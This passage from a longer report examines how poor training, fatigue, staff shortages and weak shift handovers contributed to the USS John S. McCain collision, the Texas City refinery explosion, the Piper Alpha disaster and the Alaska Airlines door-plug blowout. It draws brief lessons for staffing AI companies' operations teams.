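| 5:20:39 | The lee helm takes control of steering. The rudder moves to the centre. |
| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the left shaft. |
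| 5:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering. The tanker Alnic MC is about 580 yards away. The bridge orders sailors to aft steering. |
| 5:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the right shaft but does not match the two throttles. |
| 5:22:05 | The commanding officer orders 10 knots. Only the left shaft slows, which turns the ship further left. |
| 5:22:45 | The executive officer, the second in command, notices that the ship is slowing too little. The commanding officer orders 5 knots. |
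| 5:23:01 | Aft steering takes control while its console is set to 33 degrees of left rudder. |
| 5:23:16 | The helm takes steering back. |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helm matches the throttles. |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again, the fifth transfer of steering. |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker's bow strikes the McCain's left side. |

The collision happened 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the first transfer. It killed ten sailors, injured 48 and caused more than $100 million in damage to the destroyer, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

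The crew could have steered the ship the whole time. The helmsman reported a loss of steering in good faith, since his own controls no longer had any effect, but nobody on the bridge questioned the report or realised that the station beside him had the steering. The US safety board concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision* (2019) that three things together put the McCain in the tanker's path: the helmsman's inability to hold course, the mismatched throttles, and the brief left rudder from aft steering. The last two happened because the crew was responding to a failure that had not occurred. The crew also did not warn nearby ships by radio, which the emergency procedure required.

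The emergency began when the commanding officer tried to make the helmsman's job easier. Like the tactical director in Iraq, he ordered a modest change of settings, and the people on duty did not know how the system would respond in its current mode. He also chose a bad moment, because other ships were close by and transferring control temporarily takes attention away from the task itself. The crew could have divided the helmsman's duties in open water. Nobody had discussed this at the navigation briefing the previous afternoon, which two of the main officers on watch had not attended.

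The commanding officer had also rejected advice from three officers to bring in the Sea and Anchor Detail, a team with extra ship-handling qualifications, before entering the strait. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, he wanted to give the crew more rest, so he planned to bring the team in at 6:00 instead. Every key post would then have been handed over in heavy traffic, and the Navy called this plan a failure of risk management.

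### Sailors from another ship

Several of the sailors who controlled the McCain's steering that morning were on loan from USS Antietam, a cruiser. The Navy found that the two ships' steering systems differed significantly and that the sailors had too little training to make up for the differences. The lee helmsman was one of those on loan, and Naval Safety Command describes the console on his own ship as very different. The command now uses the case to warn that a sailor qualified on one version of a system may not be able to operate another safely.

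Even a sailor from a similar destroyer might have had trouble. Defense Daily's *U.S. Navy Looks to Neck Down 18 Configurations of Ship Control Systems* reported that the Navy later counted 18 configurations of ship controls across its surface fleet, including nine within the McCain's class. If a personnel record lists a sailor only as a qualified helmsman, the officer arranging a loan to another ship can't tell whether the sailor has used that ship's equipment. The qualification should specify the equipment, just as Waymo certifies its agents for each type of request.

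Loans were only part of the problem. Several people on the bridge lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer steering and speed control. The people in charge of their training didn't know enough to keep the qualification programme rigorous, and the most senior officer responsible for it lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering. Newcomers can learn from colleagues only if those colleagues know the answer. The manuals might not have helped either, since the NTSB recommended adding procedures for transferring control between stations and for linking the throttles.

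### Poor training or poor design

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor and found that the touch-screen design had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors", as quoted by gCaptain. The Navy had put more emphasis on the crew in its 2017 report. All three causes in the summary concerned the crew's actions or lack of knowledge, and the Navy noted that the navigation and propulsion equipment was working properly.

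Some outsiders attribute the accidents mainly to design. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings and the McCain collision as evidence for a theory that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. It quotes the Navy's own review, which found that designers tended to add automation without considering operators who were used to older equipment. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, most wanted to return to more intuitive mechanical controls, according to Naval Technology.

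The case for blaming the design is strong for the first transfer of steering. If the system had required the helmsman's agreement before another station took his steering, a beginner at the lee helm could not have taken it by accident. The system had such a safeguard, but the crew had turned it off by changing modes. Design alone can't explain why the system had run for years without a major accident, however. gCaptain attributes this to sailors who found ways to cope with the system. A sailor on loan doesn't have that tacit knowledge. A badly designed system may seem safe while experienced people run it and become dangerous when the staff changes.

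The board recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, and that helmsmen and lee helmsmen be required to demonstrate that they can transfer control between all the stations on the bridge. The steering rule works immediately, even with an inexperienced crew. Helmsmen and lee helmsmen still need to be able to transfer control because the rule doesn't apply in emergencies, when a confused transfer would do the most harm.

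### Expired certificates and missing sailors

The McCain was based in Yokosuka, Japan. Two years before the collision, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned about ships based there. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, told senators that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan, including certifications in seamanship, had expired by June 2017, up from 7% in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months.

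The Navy's schedules explain much of this. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States had 26% of their time set aside for training, while those based in Japan had none. Crews in Japan fitted in training whenever they could, which Navy staff called "train on the margins." The fleet had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, but the Navy still kept about 100 deployed overseas, so each ship had to spend more time at sea.

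The 37% of certifications that had expired across all the cruisers and destroyers in Japan was a warning that anyone in the Navy's command could have seen, although an expired certification doesn't prove that a crew has lost a skill, and the figure doesn't show how many of the McCain's had lapsed. The weak qualifications on the McCain's bridge were much harder to see, because the people who should have noticed them didn't understand the controls themselves.

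Crews were also tired. A 2014 Navy study, which was not limited to ships in Japan, found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, against a standard of 81. That left about eight and a half hours a day for sleep and everything else. Investigators found that fatigue had probably affected many of the key people on the McCain's bridge, according to Professional Mariner. The commanding officer therefore had a reason to let the crew rest, but the decision meant that the ship entered the strait without the team best qualified to steer through it.

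The shortage of sailors grew after the collision. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) compared crew sizes with those the Navy's own workload studies called for, and found that the average shortfall had risen from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. For years the Navy had compared crew sizes with the number of funded posts, which made the gap look smaller. GAO also surveyed officers and estimated that 67% had slept five hours or less a day on their most recent deployment. Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* reported, citing another GAO study, that by late 2023 the Navy was short nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors on its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines.

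That study, *Navy Readiness* (2024), was about maintenance. Of the executive officers surveyed, 63% said it was at least moderately difficult to make repairs at sea with the sailors they had. GAO found that the Navy still lent sailors from one ship to another and did not track how many of the sailors assigned to a ship were available for duty. Lending a sailor to fill a gap on one ship leaves a gap on another, which may not appear in the figures.

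In October 2023, GAO reported in *Navy Readiness* that the Navy had carried out four of the eight recommendations GAO made in 2021. Sailors on surface ships were averaging 5.25 hours of sleep, although the Navy's standard is to set aside at least 7.5 hours a day for it. By January 2026 the Navy had still completed four of the recommendations. It had put one office in charge of fatigue and expected to have a plan for managing the risk by September 2027.

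The Navy has made even less progress on its records of experience. It uses one measure for how many sailors a ship has and another for whether they have the right skills and seniority. GAO reported in *Navy Readiness* (April 2024), a separate study of crewing data, that the rules behind these measures counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts. The Navy partly agreed to remove those rules and expected to finish that September, but in May 2026 GAO was still waiting for proof that it had done so. While the rules remain, the figures may lead commanders to believe that an experienced sailor is filling a post held by a junior one.

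## Texas City and Piper Alpha: what was lost between shifts

In two oil industry disasters, crews lacked some necessary information that the previous shift had, whereas the McCain's crew misunderstood controls that were in front of them. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the day shift kept filling a tower that the night shift had begun to fill, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. On Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, a night crew in 1988 started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve, and 167 people died.

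### The tower at Texas City

The tower separated a flammable liquid called raffinate into a light part, which left from the top as vapour, and a heavy part, which left from the bottom through a valve. It was 170 feet tall, but the startup procedure called for only about 6.5 feet of liquid in the bottom. The level gauge could measure only up to about nine feet. Two high-level alarms were set to sound at 7.6 and 7.9 feet.

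*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, gives the sequence of events. At 2:15 a.m. on March 23, 2005, a month after BP had shut down this part of the refinery for maintenance, the night lead operator began to refill the tower. The first alarm sounded at 3:09, but nobody noticed that the second never did. He stopped when the gauge read 99%, and by then the tower held about 13 feet of liquid. Crews often overfilled it like this because too low a level could damage the furnace that heated the liquid.

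He then shut off the pumps and left the outlet valve closed so the day shift could continue the startup. The procedure covered only an uninterrupted startup, with no instructions for stopping halfway or resuming with a different crew.

### What the day shift did not know

The night lead operator had worked in a small control room near the tower and had not marked off the completed steps in the startup procedure. He briefly told his supervisor and the night board operator what he had done, then left shortly before 5 a.m., about an hour early. The board operator, who controlled equipment from screens in the central control room, had been running other units that night.

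The day board operator arrived at 6:06 and his predecessor, who had not filled the tower himself, left at 6:23, so they had at most 17 minutes together. The logbook had one line about the filling: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit, and to "pack" equipment meant to fill it. CSB's report words the entry differently elsewhere, but neither version includes the level or the position of the valve. The experienced day supervisor arrived at about 7:15, more than an hour late, and did not speak to anyone from the night shift.

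The night shift had filled the tower and the pipes and heat exchangers connected to it, but the day board operator took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid. He knew from earlier startups that the level usually dropped as this other equipment filled, which may be one reason a falling gauge did not worry him later. He also had no record of which steps were complete. The night shift didn't know about the failed alarm, so even a perfect handover would not have included it.

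A second misunderstanding arose within the day shift. At a morning meeting, the supervisor of a neighbouring unit heard that the startup could not go ahead because the storage tanks were believed to be full, but nobody told the crew. The lead operator then gave instructions by phone and radio about where to send the products. The board operator understood that he must not send heavy raffinate to storage, so he kept the outlet valve closed. The lead operator thought he had said this about the light raffinate, and neither of them wrote the instruction down.

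The crew resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. and removed no liquid for over three hours. A faulty gauge showed the level going down.

| Time | Level on the gauge (feet) | Estimate from the inflow (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 8.9 | 8.9 | About 13 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.7 | 63 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 85 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 118 | 140 |

The estimates need only simple arithmetic, starting from the level the board operator could see at 9:51 and assuming that nothing left the tower. Raffinate came in at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 583 gallons a minute. The full tower held 154,800 gallons, or about 911 gallons per foot of height, so the level rose by about 38 feet an hour. The actual level was higher than estimated, partly because liquid expands when heated.

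The board operator could therefore have discovered the problem without help from the night shift. Another faulty instrument showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower, but even with that outflow the estimate for 11:16 is 52 feet. But the inflow and outflow appeared on different screens, and BP had not taught its board operators to compare them.

At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe. The pressure opened three relief valves, and raffinate shot out of a vent stack open to the air. The vapour ignited at 1:20, probably when an idling pickup truck backfired. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, and another 180 people were injured. The closest trailer was 121 feet from the base of the stack.

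The poor handover only partly explains the explosion. The night shift had put in 13 of the eventual 158 feet of liquid, and the outlet valve stayed shut because two men on the day shift misunderstood each other. A proper handover might still have prevented the explosion, because if the two shifts had gone through the startup procedure line by line, they would have reached the step that sets the outlet valve to open automatically.

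### Staffing, sleep and training

The day board operator was responsible for three units. BP had calculated that running them under normal conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, leaving an hour and a half for a startup. Until 1999, two people had shared the control work for two of these units, but BP combined their jobs that year while cutting fixed costs by nearly 25%. It added the third unit in 2001. Reviews of both changes called for a second board operator during startups, but BP provided one only for certain stages. Five months before the explosion, a supervisor warned managers that the three units needed two board operators, particularly when something went wrong.

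Experienced people were at the refinery that day, but most were occupied with other work. Two technicians who knew the unit well were working on a neighbouring one, in temporary posts that paid more. The day lead operator was managing contractors, looking for a replacement part and training two newcomers. He was one of five operators working outside among the equipment. Two of the others were trainees and a third had seven months' experience there, so there were 1.5 newcomers for each experienced operator. OpenAI's reported hiring plan would produce the same ratio if 30% of its staff left in a year.

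The experienced supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and the other supervisor on shift knew little about the unit. BP's guidelines required experienced help during a startup. The procedure also required someone to confirm that there were enough staff. A trainee had initialled that step after being told to, and CSB found no evidence that anyone had discussed whether staffing was adequate.

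The crew was also short of sleep. Throughout the maintenance period they worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week. By March 23 the day board operator had worked 29 days in a row, the night lead operator 33 and the day lead operator 37. The day board operator said he slept five to six hours a night, about 1.5 hours less than usual. Over 29 days he would have lost about 43.5 hours of sleep, or about six full nights.

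CSB concluded that fatigue had probably contributed to the accident. The crew repeatedly lowered the pressure in the tower without working out why it kept rising, and tired people often fixate on one symptom like this. But the gauge reading was also misleading, and well-rested operators might have believed it too. Everyone on the crew worked the same schedule, so CSB had no rested group for comparison. BP set no limit on hours or consecutive days worked, and neither did any US regulation for refineries, although nuclear plants and airlines already had limits on working time.

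Between 1998 and 2004 BP halved the training department's budget, from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and cut its staff from 28 to eight. These figures cover all of BP's South Houston operations, of which Texas City received about 60%. Computer courses replaced many of the trainers. The unit had a training coordinator, but he spent about 5% of his time training people, partly because he was filling in for supervisors.

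Computer courses taught facts such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, but they gave operators no practice at startups, which were rare. The refinery had started this tower 19 times in five years, and the day board operator had been present for four of those startups. A simulator would have let him practise with a faulty gauge. The training department had been asking for simulators since 2000, and a BP chemical plant next door already had them. A 2001 review of the unit had called for a simulator or regular drills in which the crew would talk through an emergency. The board operator's records list one such drill, in May 2004. After the explosion, the head of training wrote that the cost of the accident could have bought several simulators for every unit in the refinery.

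BP's final report put more emphasis on the crew, blaming personnel for failing to follow established procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). BP was right that following the startup procedure would have drained the tower. But computer records showed that the level had gone above the range of the gauge in 15 of the 19 startups, including the last. Managers had access to these records and did not investigate.

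The experienced operators had passed on their own way of starting the tower. They knew that a low liquid level could wreck the furnace, so they overfilled the tower, but they did not know how dangerous a high level was. A newcomer who carefully copied them would not have learned of that danger either, so keeping all the veterans would not have been enough.

### The pump on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha stood about 110 miles from Aberdeen. It had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that includes propane and butane. Normally one ran while the other was on standby. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the disaster. *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American engineering body, summarises his findings.

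On July 6, 1988, the standby pump was out of service for maintenance. The day shift had also removed its relief valve for testing and loosely fitted a metal plate over the opening. The valve work was unfinished when the shift ended, and those in charge decided to continue it the next day instead of working overtime.

A permit-to-work system was supposed to prevent anyone from starting the pump in this state. Under such a system, workers need a written permit to begin a dangerous maintenance job, and others can see from the permit that the work is under way. *Why are good communications important?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a permit as a means of communication between the people who run a site and those who do the work. On Piper Alpha, a maintenance supervisor with an unfinished job had to take the permit in person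 to the operations staff member responsible for it, who was supposed to inspect the work before suspending the permit.

The supervisor returned the valve permit to the control room but did not tell the operations staff that the valve was still off. At the shift change, the operations staff discussed the work on the pump but not the valve. Nobody had recorded that the valve was off in the control room log or the maintenance log either. The pump had a separate permit, and neither permit referred to the other. Staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the safety office.

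Later that evening the running pump failed. Without a working pump, the liquid would soon have risen high enough to shut down the platform. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the night shift knew the day shift had taken the standby pump out of service but thought the maintenance had not begun. They found the pump permit, restored the power and started the pump. They could easily have failed to notice that a valve was missing, because it belonged in another part of the platform and its position was hard to see from the pump.

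Nobody can be certain of this sequence. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that little physical evidence remained and that none of the platform's senior managers survived. The inquiry considered many other explanations and concluded that a leak of as little as 30 kg of condensate through the loosely covered opening most likely caused the first explosion.

The permit procedure might have worked if people had followed it. Supervisors often left permits on the control room desk at the end of a shift, and operations staff often suspended them without inspecting the work. A safety operator who monitored the system reported no problems, so managers assumed there were none. However, a worker had died in 1987 partly because of a fault in the permit system, and the company, Occidental, had pleaded guilty in the resulting court case. A senior maintenance technician had also raised concerns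 at the company's headquarters earlier in 1988.

Handovers had even less structure. According to the website Human Factors 101, Cullen found no written procedure for them, and the lead production operator decided for himself what to write down and pass on. One member of staff told the inquiry, "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on."

The handover explains how the fire probably started but not why so many people died. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers. Pipelines from other platforms fed the fire, and those platforms took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down. The crew had also switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps after the explosion. In the living quarters, 81 people died from smoke while waiting for instructions. In Hansard (1990), the official record of the UK Parliament, the energy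 secretary reports Cullen's view that far fewer might have died there if someone had told them to get out however they could.

New arrivals got only brief emergency training, and the company often waived even that for people who said they had worked offshore elsewhere. Several survivors had never learned where the life rafts were. The Navy similarly assumed that experience elsewhere was enough for the sailors it lent to the McCain.

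The government also had too few inspectors. Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, told Parliament that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations and that nine of the 46 jobs in the safety section had been vacant. The minister did not dispute these figures in his reply, but said that his department had struggled to recruit people with the right skills and had raised their pay by 23%.

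### Poor handovers that caused no accident

Investigators examined these two handovers because people had died. Accident reports leave out poor handovers that were not followed by an accident, so nobody can calculate from these reports alone how much a poor handover adds to the risk.

Accident reports alone can't show whether poor handovers make accidents more likely, because poor handovers may simply be common. If half of all handovers at a refinery were poor but this made no difference to safety, any given accident would still have a 50% chance of following a poor one. If nine in ten were poor, the chance would be 90%. To measure the extra risk, someone would also have to judge the quality of handovers on days without accidents. With two shifts a day, Texas City had 730 handovers a year for each job that ran around the clock. Trials of structured handovers in hospitals have made a more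 direct comparison.

HSE's *Shift handover* states that most of the accidents caused by failed communication at handover involved planned maintenance. The same caution applies here, because maintenance may make a handover more dangerous, or it may simply be going on during a large share of handovers.

Accident reports normally leave out much of what happens when nothing goes wrong, but the Texas City computer records include it. In 14 of the 18 earlier startups, the level went above the range of the gauge without an explosion. To the crews, this must have looked like evidence that overfilling was safe. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, had made a better comparison in 1996, using 15 years of operations, including the uneventful periods. It found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than during normal running, but nobody at Texas City had similar figures for handovers.

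An accident report can still show how a failure happened, sometimes without statistics. The Piper Alpha night crew would hardly have started the pump if they had known it had no relief valve. If Cullen's most likely explanation is correct, the missing information was a cause of the disaster. The case that the handover helped cause the Texas City accident is weaker, because the day board operator could see that the level was high and still thought it was normal.

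### How to hand over a shift

HSE divides a handover into three parts: the person leaving prepares, the two people talk, and the person arriving checks the information while taking over. The talk should be face to face and two-way, with both people responsible for making sure the information is understood. They should also use a written record, such as a log designed around what the next shift needs to know.

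At Texas City, preparation for the handover failed when the night lead operator left at 5 a.m. without marking the completed steps. The two board operators met in person, but only the lead operator, who had already gone home, could have answered detailed questions about the tower. At Piper Alpha, the shifts discussed the right pump but not the missing valve. A log with a space for "safety devices removed" would have prompted them to discuss it, and the night crew would have found the valve missing if they had then gone to check.

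HSE also tells employers to identify the riskier handovers and to give each one as much time as it needs. Extra time is particularly important when:

- the plant is in an unusual state, such as a half-finished startup;
- maintenance continues from one shift into the next;
- someone has removed or switched off a safety device;
- an experienced person is handing over to a newcomer;
- the person taking over has been away for a long time.

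Someone returning to a chatbot monitoring desk after two weeks' holiday, for example, needs to know about everything that changed while they were away, and the previous night's notes won't cover it. At Texas City, 17 minutes was very little time for a tower in the middle of a startup.

A fixed form can help people remember routine items, but it can also leave no room for the unusual one that matters most. Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* reports that researchers who reviewed such tools warned about this and advised employers to choose a format that suits their work. An open question at the end, such as "What would surprise me tonight?", could prompt people to mention things the form leaves out.

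The other way to reduce the risk is to have fewer handovers. HSE advises companies to plan maintenance so that it finishes within one shift. But finishing a late job may mean overtime, which adds to fatigue. Twelve-hour shifts similarly cut handovers from three a day to two, but people work longer. It is usually better not to start a job late in the day, particularly if it involves removing a safety valve.

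Many companies had not acted on this advice. According to the Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10*, HSE studied handovers at 16 offshore companies and found that some gave staff too little training or written guidance. Some also did little or nothing to check how well handovers were going. The note does not give the number of companies with each fault.

### Testing whether a crew is large enough

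A good handover is little help if the next shift has too few people to act on it. HSE was worried that chemical companies were cutting control room staff too far, so it commissioned a way to test this, described in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001). Assessors choose specific emergencies, including those with the worst consequences and those that create the most work. For each one, they ask whether the people on duty could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant back to a safe state in time.

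The first part of the method has eight sets of yes-or-no questions. In one set, the assessors ask whether the control room operator ever leaves the room. If so, they compare the longest absence with the shortest time in which an emergency could become impossible to stop. They also ask how an alarm would reach the operator and whether there is a back-up. With other questions, they check that people who could help with a diagnosis would be free to come, and that someone else would call the emergency services so that the operator could concentrate on the plant.

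The second part has 12 "ladders" for matters such as training, fatigue and teamwork. On the bottom rung of the training ladder, newcomers learn informally from their colleagues. Higher up, new operators get formal training and a test on major emergencies, and near the top everyone regularly practises these emergencies on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise. Texas City had no simulator and one recorded drill, so it would have been far below the top rungs.

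The method shows when there are too few people but does not calculate the right number. If a crew fails the test, the company can hire more people or change something else, such as the alarms. It should repeat the test before any staffing change and again within six months after it. The assessment team should include both experienced and inexperienced operators from different shifts, since newcomers may struggle with a procedure that veterans find easy.

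HSE's *Human factors* lists the method as essential guidance for companies that change their staffing. The Energy Institute, an industry body, published a user guide, *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), that extends the method to automated plants. The evidence for it is modest. Brabazon and Conlin tested the method in case studies and judged it practical and hard to manipulate, but did not show that companies using it have fewer accidents.

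An AI company could test its crews in a similar way. Waymo could have asked whether its agents could cope with a large blackout, including calls from the fire brigade. xAI could have asked who would notice an unauthorised prompt edit at 3:15 a.m. and whether that person was allowed to undo it. A fast-growing company would need to test the people currently on the rota, because last year's crew may have been much more experienced.

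The Texas City timeline shows what such a test can reveal. The level gauge was giving false readings, so the first clear warning was a rise in pressure at 12:41 p.m., 33 minutes before liquid spilled over the top. The board operator began opening the outlet valve within about a minute of the warning, but heavy raffinate did not start flowing out until 12:59. A reliable gauge would have given the crew more than three hours. A second board operator looking at the same gauge would have helped only if he had the time and training to compare the flow in with the flow out. An automatic cut-off for the inflow would have worked even with one tired operator at the board.

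## Boeing's door plug: production with a less experienced workforce

Texas City had experienced people on site who were busy with other work, while at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, the mechanic who normally opened a type of panel called a door plug was on leave on September 18 and 19, 2023. Somebody else opened one, and the next day somebody closed it without its four bolts. On January 5, 2024, the plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, but seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

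### Four bolts

The 737-9 has an opening on each side, behind the wing, for an extra emergency exit. Airlines with certain seating layouts don't need the exit, so Boeing can fill the opening with a plug. The plug is a panel 29 inches wide and 59 inches high with an ordinary passenger window, and from inside the cabin it looks like the rest of the wall.

Twelve stops on the plug press against matching stops on the frame, so air pressure in the cabin can't push the plug out. The stops only work while the plug stays down, and the four bolts keep it there. To open the plug, a mechanic removes the bolts, lifts it until its stops clear those on the frame, and tips the top outwards. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the plug without its bolts moved upwards by fractions of an inch on earlier flights, until its stops slipped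 clear of the frame. A pilot walking round the aircraft before take-off could not easily have seen that the plug had moved.

### How the bolts came to be missing

The fuselage arrived from the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with the plug properly bolted. On September 1, 2023, Boeing staff recorded five damaged rivets beside it. Spirit had a crew at Renton for such repairs, but the two companies took more than two weeks to decide what to do. A Spirit contractor recorded on September 6 that he had replaced the rivets, but a Boeing inspector found that somebody had only painted over them. The contractor later explained that he had confused the aircraft with another. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept moving down the production line.

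Spirit's crew needed the plug open to replace the rivets, but only Boeing staff could open it. Under Boeing's rules, anyone who disturbs finished work must create a removal record, which is a kind of written handover. It cancels the inspectors' earlier approval, lists the steps for restoring the work and shows who must sign for each one. On the evening of September 17, someone wrote in Boeing's log of production problems that any removal would need a record first. An entry at 7 a.m. the next day recorded that a mechanic was opening the "door".

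Nobody created the record. The door manager had asked a team lead to open a "mid door" and then told him it was probably a plug. The lead told investigators he replied that a plug needed special tools, which he didn't have. He had never opened one. The plug was open by 10:53 a.m., but nobody who gave a statement or interview said they knew who had opened it. The manager said he did not remember asking for it to be opened.

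At 5:09 p.m. on September 19, the plug was still open. A photograph sent about an hour and a half later shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible locations. Only the door team had permission to close a plug, and none of them worked the evening shift. The evening crew had no record of which parts to reinstall, much like the night crew on Piper Alpha, who didn't know that a safety valve was missing. The next day, an inspector approved the rivet work by checking its paperwork, after other workers had covered the plug with wall panels. Alaska Airlines took delivery on October 31.

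### One expert in a team of 24

The door team had 24 members. The most experienced had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years and believed he was the only one who could handle every type. He had shown one colleague, possibly two, how to open a plug. The NTSB interviewed four other members, none of whom had ever opened a plug. Each had worked on 737 doors for less than two years, although one had been at Boeing for 15 years.

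Boeing kept no record of which tasks each team member had learned, so a manager could not look up who else might be able to open a plug. New members learned by shadowing a colleague for a few months, which works for jobs that come up on every aircraft. But in the roughly 20 months from the start of 2022 until the accident aircraft was in production, Renton recorded plug removals on only six aircraft. Even if the 24 members had taken turns, each would have worked on a plug about once every seven years.

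Boeing lost many experienced people after two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. It cut production, stopped hiring and did not replace people who left. During the pandemic it reduced its staff further, particularly among those old enough to retire. Output fell from about 52 aircraft a month to fewer than 10. In 2022 Boeing began hiring quickly to restore production. Many of these recruits had never worked in manufacturing, whereas earlier recruits had often come from airlines, suppliers or the armed forces. The head of the 737 programme told investigators that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to 25% or 30% in a decade.

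By early 2023, experienced workers were reporting that the newcomers needed more training. Boeing's head of quality knew of no assessment of the risks of a less experienced workforce. Boeing did assess risks before it raised the production rate, but the NTSB found that the company's indicators mostly prompted action after a problem had appeared. A list of rare tasks and the people able to do them would have shown in advance that the factory depended on one man for door plugs.

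### Inexperience or bad instructions

The NTSB named Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight" as the probable cause of the plug's in-flight separation. Staff needed these to follow the parts removal process consistently and correctly, which was meant to document the removed bolts and hardware and ensure that someone put them back. The board found that ineffective surveillance and audit planning by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed to the accident, and that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix repeated violations of the same process. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said that such an accident "only happens when there are multiple system failures" (OPB, 2025).

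Inexperience does not appear in the statement of probable cause. The board thought a relatively inexperienced workforce could meet the standards if it had thorough training, clear guidance and effective oversight. The board never learned who opened the plug, so it could not determine whether that person understood that a record was needed. All the door team members it interviewed had created removal records before, and Boeing had given its manufacturing staff a course on them in 2020 and 2022.

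The written instruction was itself a serious problem. It ran to more than 50 pages and had more exceptions than rules. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years, and staff had been violating it for at least that long. Many of those violations must date from years when the workforce was more experienced, so keeping the veterans would not have stopped the violations. But the absent expert said he created a record whenever he opened a plug, and he would have known where the bolts went, so inexperience probably made a bad procedure more dangerous.

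Investigators heard different accounts of pressure from managers. One door team member said that workers had "been put in uncharted waters" and should not have had to open plugs, according to documents from the NTSB's 2024 hearing quoted by Fortune (2024). In its final report, the board said that nobody it interviewed had described pressure to do work beyond their abilities, but it considered the group too small to judge Boeing's safety culture. Boeing surveyed a larger group of about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, and only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024).

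The subcommittee also obtained the results of a six-week FAA audit that followed the accident. The FAA recorded 23 cases in which employees failed to follow a process or lacked proficiency. That category mixes people who didn't know how to do a job with people who knew how but took a shortcut, and training would mostly help the first group.

FAA rules called for destroying records of a violation five years after the case closed, unless someone authorised keeping them longer. In the year to September 2023, FAA auditors at Renton alleged 68 violations. None specifically concerned the removal instruction, although inspectors knew about its history. The NTSB recommended that the FAA keep the old records and let inspectors use them.

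### What Boeing changed

Boeing now requires new door team members to watch each task on a list, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. If the list includes opening door plugs, real aircraft may not provide enough practice. At the rate of 2022 and 2023, it would take almost three years for ten aircraft to need a plug opened, and that would train only one person. For rare tasks, a factory needs either a practice model or a short list of qualified people and a rule that nobody starts the job until one of them is there.

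Boeing has also halved the length of the removal instruction, according to its *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, and its software lets only people with extra training start a removal record. An aircraft may no longer move to the next position on the line with important work unfinished unless Boeing has assessed the risk and planned how to deal with it.

A new plug design depends less on training. Two extra devices would hold the plug down even without bolts, and the wall panels would not fit unless the devices were engaged. Cords would also keep removed bolts hanging in plain view. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting the design to new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

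### The cap on production

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type after the accident. Inspectors found the bolts in place on every other aircraft they checked, so this mistake was rare. But the agency was worried about the whole production line. On January 24, 2024, the FAA (2024) announced that Boeing could not expand 737 MAX production or add assembly lines until it had resolved its quality problems. This capped production at 38 aircraft a month.

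The production cap is the part of this case that other fast-growing organisations could copy most directly. A cap reduces the need for new staff and gives recent recruits time to learn. By the report's tenure formula, if a workforce has 10% turnover and grows by 25% in a year, 28% of its members at the end of the year are newcomers, compared with 10% if it doesn't grow. A door mechanic with 18 months' experience in September 2023 would have had more than three and a half years by October 2025, when the FAA first raised the limit. The cap also gave Boeing a strong financial reason to fix its problems. It did not limit headcount, so Boeing could hire and train people before it needed them to increase output.

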